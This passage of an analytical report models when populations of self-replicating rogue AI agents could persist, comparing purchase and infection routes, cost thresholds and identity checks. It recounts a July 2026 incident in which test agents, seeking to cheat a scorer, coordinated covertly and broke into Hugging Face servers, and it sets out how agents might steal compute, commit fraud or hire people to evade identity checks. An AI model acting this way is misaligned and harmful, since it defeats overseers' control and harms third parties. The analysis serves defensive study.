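To find how p(N) might rise, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. The agents must find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and a machine, and get the new system working. The model assumes that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that still fail, but also multiplies the work by a fixed number. Doubling the work therefore cuts the probability of failure by a constant fraction. If N agents do N times as much useful work as one,

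p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability of a group of size N_ref that somebody has tested. The *collaboration gain* β measures how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, so the critical size is 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents.

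The table also assumes that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so a success doubles the population before losses, and a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 128 | 16.3% | −3.7% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

Growth just above the threshold is slow. With such a small collaboration gain, the chance of success would reach 50 percent only at about 300 million agents.

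Luck also matters more than the averages suggest. When agents make separate attempts, good and bad luck even out across a large population, but here the whole population succeeds or fails together. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds on average. A population that has one success and four failures multiplies by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 0.74, so it loses about a quarter of its members. The average stays level only because a few populations have several early successes and become very large. With these values of κ and μ, a typical population shrinks unless it has at least about 7,800 agents, far more than the critical size of 463. The gap is smaller when each success adds fewer agents and losses are proportionally lower.

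### How well anyone could estimate the critical size

Small changes in the other terms change the threshold a lot, because the formula raises their ratio to the power 1/β. If 16 agents succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would fall from 463 to 244. A 10 percent increase in losses would raise the critical size to about 950, and a 50 percent increase would raise it to 21,000. If μ were at least as large as κ, no population would be large enough to grow. Removing agents faster is therefore a powerful defence in this model, at least against a population that is still small.

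Nobody has measured β for the task of adding agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, the critical size would be 1,780 at the lowest of those values and 88 at the highest. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, and the critical size would be 45 at the lowest value and 23 at the highest.

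Each fit uses only three group sizes, and many other curves would pass close to the same points. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits only as a check that their formula is consistent with the data. They also cite software tasks on which success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This result supports the general shape of p(N), but reproducing software may have little in common with breaking into a guarded network.

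They recommend that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how success changes, and repeat this for each new generation of models. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent security results cover at most 16 agents. The twentyfold range from SEC-Bench Pro is a good reason to test larger groups, since results from small groups barely narrow down the threshold.

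### One success for everybody

The model assumes that a success helps every member equally. This could be true if the agents found a flaw in a cloud service that let each of them start another agent. If they instead captured a cluster with room for 100 agents, a population of 1,000 would gain no more than a population of 50. With the table's other values unchanged, the critical size would then disappear, and the population would settle at an average of about 74 agents.

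The critical size of 463 also depends on the agents all attacking one hard target, or many targets that are hard for the same reason. If a larger population instead split into groups of 16 that attacked different targets, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, three groups would have a 27 percent chance of at least one success. That would already exceed the 20 percent the population needs, provided that one success let all 48 agents add others, as the model assumes.

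Working together may also become less efficient as a group grows. Crawley and Tanaka give three variations on their example:

| How useful work changes with population | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| rises in proportion to N | above 463 |
| rises more slowly, as N^0.72 | above 1,714 |
| levels off, with a characteristic size of 1,500 | above 550 |
| peaks at 1,500 and then falls | between 761 and 2,610 |

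In the last case, congestion gives the population an upper limit as well as a lower one. The agents could avoid that limit by dividing into separate groups or leaving some members idle. Running out of machines to break into would also limit the population.

Larger populations may also lose members faster because they are easier to notice. If the share lost per attempt starts at 20 percent and rises by two percentage points for every thousand agents, the population in the example grows only when it has between about 870 and 2,000 agents. If the share rises by 2.5 points per thousand, the population does not grow at any size.

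### Costs that a group can share

A population that buys its copies can have a critical size without any joint attacks. Take the earlier agents, which each earn $30 per day, spend $20, cost $200 to start and last 30 days on average. After setting aside $6.67 per day for replacements, each has $3.33 left. Suppose the group also needs something that costs $100 per day in total, such as a person who holds its accounts. Split among N copies, the cost is 100/N each, so

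g = (30 − 20 − 100/N)/200 − 1/30

This is zero when N is 30. Smaller groups can't replace their losses, and groups of fewer than ten can't even pay their bills.

An outside sponsor matters more here than in the basic budget model, where a population that earns too little shrinks again when the subsidy ends. Here a sponsor could make a single payment of $12,000 for 60 copies. Each copy's share of the fixed cost would be $1.67 per day, and the population would start to grow on its own earnings, with an initial doubling time of about 83 days.

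Falling income per copy works against this advantage of size. If the copies draw on a fixed pool of demand, adding more reduces each copy's share of the $100 but eventually leaves each with less work.

| Customers' total spending per day | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30 to 3,746 |
| $2,000 | 30 to 71 |
| $1,000 | 30 to 34 |
| $800 | none |

The two limits are equal in a market of $900 per day. A smaller market cannot employ the 30 copies needed to cover the fixed cost, so a sponsor could only delay the population's decline.

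Malware customers already face costs of this kind. StealC, the password-stealing program, rents for $300 per month, or about $10 per day. The American machine in the earlier example earns 2 cents per day, of which 0.75 cents goes to replacement and 1.25 cents is left for the rent. A customer needs 800 such machines before their earnings can support any growth.

Pooled reserves can also create a critical size. Suppose a lone copy goes bankrupt after ten days on average because its customers pay irregularly, and that sharing money divides this risk by the number of copies in the group. In a group of N copies, bankruptcy then removes 1/(10N) of the copies per day, and takedowns remove another 1/30. Each copy earns a surplus of $10 per day, which pays for 1/20 of a new copy. Births equal losses when N is six, so a smaller group would shrink on average and a larger one would grow. Real pools would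 probably help less, since one lost customer or closed account could affect every member.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a large scale. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. This was impossible for some programs, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

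METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials, and the next day it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others joined in.

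This is some evidence that larger groups can do things smaller ones can't. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which an agent working alone would have had little reason to do. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in that period, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. No one ran the same attack with smaller groups, so the incident can't be used to estimate β.

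Whether the population grew depends on what counts as an addition. Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as a case of recruiting AI systems that were already running. If recruits count, the group using the board grew from one agent to about 1,200. But OpenAI had launched those agents, in several batches, and would have launched them without the board. METR's timeline records no agent starting another.

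The early recruitment figures don't show the board growing faster as it got larger. Fifty-three agents posted in its first three hours and only another 23 in the next three. Many more arrived after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Some agents may have read the board without posting, but OpenAI clearly supplied the new agents.

The agents did leave other programs running. According to OpenAI, they executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets. One agent built a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Agents also created pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) at both companies. These gave existing agents more machines to control, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe any of them as running a language model, and a script that waits for an agent's commands isn't a copy of that agent. The published accounts therefore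 document recruitment and captured machines, but no confirmed case of an agent adding a running copy.

The incident also bears on the assumption of constant losses. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI replaced the service and wiped an earlier message board. A smaller group might have escaped notice for longer. But on 27 June OpenAI had received an alert about the same kind of activity and let the test continue, so detection did not always lead to removal.

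Losses during the attack were far from independent. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

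## Which model fits a self-funding AI agent

An agent that pays its own running costs can replicate by purchase or by infection. It might save up for another server, or break into one and keep the money. Which model applies therefore depends on what limits the agent's replication, not on whether it funds itself.

### The case for the purchase model

The argument rests on three premises:

- A new copy costs money, and lack of money is what holds births back.
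- The money comes from customers, who want only so much of the agent's work.
- Companies that sell computing will sell it to anyone who can pay, so the agent doesn't need to find a flaw in their machines.

If all three are true, the budget equation applies. Income per copy falls as copies multiply, the number of vulnerable machines does not affect births, and the population persists only if a copy can earn the break-even income, c + kδ.

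There is a serious objection to each premise. The calculations below use the earlier agents, which earn $30 and spend $20 per day, cost $200 to start, and last 30 days on average.

### Stolen computing

An agent that can run a business may also be able to break into a server, in which case money would no longer limit how many copies it can make. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a data-centre graphics processor that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 per hour. Capturing a server with one A100 would save the agent $24 to $48 per day, which gives it a good reason to try.

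But stealing takes time that the agent could spend working. If it spends 6.7 days looking for a vulnerable machine, it gives up $200 of income, the price of a bought copy. The bought copy earns a surplus of $10 per day for 30 days, or $300. A captured copy pays no rent, so it earns the same $300 in ten days, about as long as companies typically take to notice an intruder. On these figures, stealing is more profitable than buying only if the search takes less than about a week.

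Nobody knows how long the search would take. Air and colleagues expect the number of suitable servers to grow, because capable models are getting smaller and more servers have graphics processors. Two of the models they tested already fit on the best consumer graphics cards. So the first premise is true only of agents for which buying is cheaper than stealing, and there may be fewer such agents in future.

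### Income from fraud

A swindler has to reach people who will fall for the trick, just as a worm has to reach vulnerable machines. Victims may learn, and warnings protect others. This suggests that an epidemic model would describe an agent's income from fraud better than one that assumes a fixed pool of demand.

Suppose each copy sends 3,000 messages per day and one recipient in 10,000 pays $100. The copy earns $30 per day. It breaks even at $26.67 per day, or one payment per 11,250 messages, so growth stops if warnings dissuade a ninth of the people who would have paid. Growth therefore requires a minimum proportion of gullible people, just as a worm that makes a fixed number of contacts needs a minimum proportion of vulnerable machines to spread.

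Even so, a victim provides money rather than turning into a copy of the agent. The money goes into a wallet along with any other income, and one payment might cover half a copy or ten. An agent that lost all its victims could look for legitimate work, an option that a worm without hosts doesn't have. The budget equation therefore still describes the agents, even if the epidemic model can describe their victims.

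The copies' long-term survival depends on whether new victims keep appearing. In the earlier example, fraud worth $20,000 per day supported 750 copies. At $100 per victim, that requires 200 victims per day. If only 100,000 people are susceptible and nobody pays twice, the supply would run out in 500 days at that rate, and income would fall well before then. If another 200 people become susceptible every day, the population of copies can last.

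Agents can also get money from speculators, rather than from work or fraud. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets depend on a single source of money, typically a "meme coin" that they issue and speculators buy. One project, Spore.fun, lets such agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. But speculators have only so much money to spend on an agent's coin, so this demand is limited too. Qu and colleagues also consider it fragile, because a platform can change its rules.

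### Identity checks

A cloud company that checks its customers' identities resembles a patched machine because the agent can reach it but gains nothing from doing so. If enough companies introduced checks, an agent might run out of sellers the way a worm runs out of hosts.

Refusals by cloud companies would limit an agent less than patching limits a worm, because a vulnerable machine supports one copy, while a cloud company can sell thousands of servers. Patching 99 percent of vulnerable machines would stop even the illustrative worm, which has an R0 of 43. If 99 out of 100 cloud companies refused to serve an agent, it could still buy servers for all its copies from the remaining one, until that company ran out of capacity or raised its prices.

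An agent may also be able to pay to get past identity checks. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a platform on which agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could hire someone there to open an account. If each copy needs a new identity and an identity costs $50, the founding cost rises to $250 and the break-even income to $28.33, so the population still grows. At $100 per identity, the break-even income is $30 and growth stops. Using one $100 identity for ten servers adds only $10 to the cost of each, but the company can shut down all ten by banning one customer.

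Immunity is a better comparison for the identities themselves. If agents steal identities from real people, use each one once, and lose it when a company bans it, each new copy uses up one identity. The people whose identities the agents can still steal are the vulnerable hosts. If the agents bought identities from thieves instead, money would again limit replication.

### Three questions for any case

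Three questions help classify a population of agents: what does creating a copy use up, what runs short as the population grows, and what ends a copy?

| Agent | A birth uses up | What runs short | What ends a copy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rents servers from lawful income | money | paid work | closed account or empty wallet | purchase |
| lives on captured GPUs | a vulnerable GPU machine | vulnerable GPU machines | cleanup by the owner | infection |
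| uses stolen model access | all or part of a stolen key | keys that it can steal | cancelled key | infection, if it steals the keys itself |
| lives on scams | money | people who will still pay | closed account, frozen funds or empty wallet | purchase |
| instruction passed between agents | a running agent that will follow it | agents that don't yet follow it | restored settings | infection |

The right model depends on what creating a new copy uses up. Growth will stop when a resource needed for copying runs short, and δ should include losses from whatever ends a copy.

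An AI agent that funds itself through scams can seem to fit both models. It spends money on each new copy, but it stops growing when it runs out of people to deceive. It could survive by switching to another way of making money, but an investigator who looked only at the shortage of victims might treat it as an infection and expect it to die out once everyone had heard the warning.

The agent on captured GPUs may earn money too, but it doesn't need any to copy itself. If it started buying access to machines that other criminals had captured, each new copy would cost money, and it would grow like a client of a pay-per-install service.

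Stolen model access is an awkward case because a key doesn't provide the computer needed to run the program that calls the model. A small computer is enough, but an agent with 50 usable keys and money for ten small servers can run only ten copies if it puts one key on each server. More keys would not help it, just as more processor time doesn't help a Tierra parasite that has no host in range.

When the classification is unclear, one test is whether more money or more hosts would lead to more copies. Money limits replication if a gift of a million dollars would increase the number of copies made next week, and hosts limit it if ten thousand newly vulnerable servers would. The money would make no difference to an instruction that spreads between agents, because the agents' owners already pay for the computing.

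### When an agent uses both routes

Some agents would respond to either gift, because they can capture machines and buy them. If a copy founds βV others per day by contact and (r − c)/k by purchase, then

g = βV + (r − c)/k − δ

Suppose each route provides 0.02 births per copy per day and the removal rate is 0.03. With either route alone, the growth rate g is −0.01 and the population halves every 69 days, but with both, g is +0.01 and the population doubles in the same time.

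The copy earns $24 per day and spends $20, leaving a $4 surplus that funds 0.02 purchases per day at $200 each. Without captures, its break-even income would be $26. Captures that add 0.02 births per day save the population $4 per copy per day in founding costs, which lowers the break-even income to $22. Similarly, making 0.02 purchases per day reduces the number of vulnerable hosts the population needs to a third of what it would need if it only captured machines.

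This calculation still uses a running cost of $20 per day for every copy. But captured machines cost no rent, so they also lower *c*. If the copies pool their money, they can use the savings to buy more copies, and the share of copies running on captured machines settles at about 29 percent. The average running cost falls to about $14 per day, and purchases rise from 0.02 to 0.049 per copy per day.

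| Routes in use | Growth rate g (per day) | Population |
|---|---|---|
| contact only | −0.01 | halves in 69 days |
| purchase only | −0.01 | halves in 69 days |
| both, same running cost everywhere | +0.01 | doubles in 69 days |
| both, captured machines rent-free | +0.039 | doubles in 18 days |
| both, rent-free, but captured machines last only ten days | +0.015 | doubles in 46 days |

Rent matters so much because it takes five sixths of a copy's income. A copy on a captured machine has $24 per day to spend on new copies, six times as much as a copy on a rented server. Even if owners reclaim captured machines after ten days on average, the population grows faster than it would if copies paid rent on those machines and kept them for 33 days.

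Defenders can still end this population by closing either route, since neither provides enough births alone.

Adding the routes assumes that a copy can search for machines without doing less paid work. If a copy on a rented server spent half its time searching and its income fell to $12 per day, it could not pay its rent. The copy would then have to divide its time between the routes, and their combined effect could be much smaller than the table shows.

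### Disagreements about facts

Much of the published debate concerns *rogue* agents, which run without human control, and whether they could buy graphics processors. Some people in online discussions think it would be very hard to stop them. Large numbers of gaming cards and data-centre processors are spread around the world, and nobody tracks them. Agents could hire people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake start-ups. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, so that finding one would not expose the rest.

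Others reply that it would be hard to stop agents from earning money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. They expect agents that spend large sums to attract police attention. One proposal, which its supporter considers feasible now, is to require identity checks at every computing provider.

The dispute is mostly about *k* and δ, which depend on how much it costs to get past the strictest check an agent can't avoid and how long a rented server lasts before somebody shuts it down. One participant in the debate said they had just rented three machines, each with eight H100 processors, without an identity check. This is evidence that at least one seller didn't require one, but that seller might start to if rogue agents became regular customers.

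Larger models also cost more to run. The participants assumed that a leading model might take up 5 terabytes. An H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least eight machines with eight processors each. At the prices that Air and colleagues give for H100s, the rent would be about $3,800 to $6,100 per day. Such a cluster could run many agents at once, but together they would have to earn that much. The agents most likely to cover their costs may therefore be those that run on a single processor.

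The most detailed account of such a population is a scenario. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project. In Ånestrand's version, the first wave of rogue agents follows the open release of a capable model in mid-2026, and about 100,000 are running by November. Their aims vary:

| Main aim | Share of rogue agents |
|---|---|
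| earning money | 70% |
| cyberwarfare | 20% |
| other goals, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% |
| destruction | 3% |

The money-earners dominate partly because the people who release them give them starting funds, and partly because they concentrate on income. They spend most of that income on more computing and send some to their owners. They therefore reproduce by purchase, with the starting funds acting as a subsidy and the payments to owners as a tax.

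At the running example's costs, 70,000 such copies would need about $1.9 million per day to replace their losses. A month at that rate would roughly equal Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's $58 million valuation of all the Monero they traced to criminal campaigns over several years. That is not impossible, especially if agents cost less to run than in the example, but nobody has yet confirmed a case of one copy buying another with its earnings.

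Ånestrand also expects identity checks to be only partly effective. In the scenario, various countries introduce rules in early 2027 that require cloud companies to check customers thoroughly, and many places make it a crime to pay a rogue agent. Many agents get around the checks by hacking, stealing identities, or paying and deceiving people to help them. Some governments instead welcome the agents as extra workers. The number of rogue agents reaches about 1 million that spring and 1.7 million by mid-year.

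Part of that growth comes from a more capable model, Agent-2, which leaks and replaces most of the existing rogue agents. Greater ability would help it win customers, but the scenario describes Agent-2 as very large, so it would cost more to run. In the earlier freelance tests, the most capable model did the best work but would still have lost money at its spending limit. Whether Agent-2 would displace smaller models depends on how much more it could earn per dollar of computing.

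### Disagreements about the model

Other claims would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on the costs and earnings. One participant suggests that something like exponential growth follows if a graphics processor costs $1 per hour and an agent can steadily earn $1 per hour. By the budget equation, that agent never starts a copy, because it has nothing left after paying its rent. With a founding cost of $200 and an average life of 30 days, it would have to earn about $1.28 per hour to replace itself.

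Qu and colleagues also overlook the persistence threshold when they argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them from existing, because agents can spread across providers and countries. In a model with a threshold, pressure that makes agents rarer can also end the lineage. If controls raise the break-even income from $26.67 to $31 and copies still earn $30, the population declines to zero even though no provider has blocked it completely. If people kept releasing new agents, some would always exist, as in Cadotte's example of a population sustained by newcomers. That would confirm Qu and colleagues' claim without showing that the agents could replace themselves.

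To end a population of rogue agents, detection has to work even when there are few copies. Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and overlook this when they point out that agents with more labour are easier to find and shut down. If they are right, the removal rate rises as the population grows. Suppose it rises by one percentage point per day for every 500 copies. The running example's population would then stop growing at about 830 copies, but it would not die out, because small groups would still be hard to find.

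People also disagree about what the agents would have to achieve. Sceptics argue that to matter, rogue agents would need to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing. One participant who thinks rogue agents would be hard to eliminate does not claim that they could get even 5 percent of the world's graphics processors, and thinks the world could shut them out of most of the supply. These positions are compatible because the threshold describes only persistence, and a few thousand copies could persist for years without competing with any AI company.

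The argument about lawful competition assumes, as one commenter expects, that companies will let their own agents rent servers and start copies while keeping the power to shut them down. These agents would take up the profitable work until the price of AI services fell to the cost of computing, or the cost of computing rose to match that price. This is the R* rule in economic terms, and it follows if the rogue agents sell the same services at no lower cost.

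In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue agents find other customers on the Black Box, a freelance marketplace that somebody sets up on the dark web. Companies that operate openly would presumably stay out of such a market, so their agents would not drive down wages there. Whether rogue agents could earn enough there to keep running depends on how much customers spend and how many human criminals want the same jobs.
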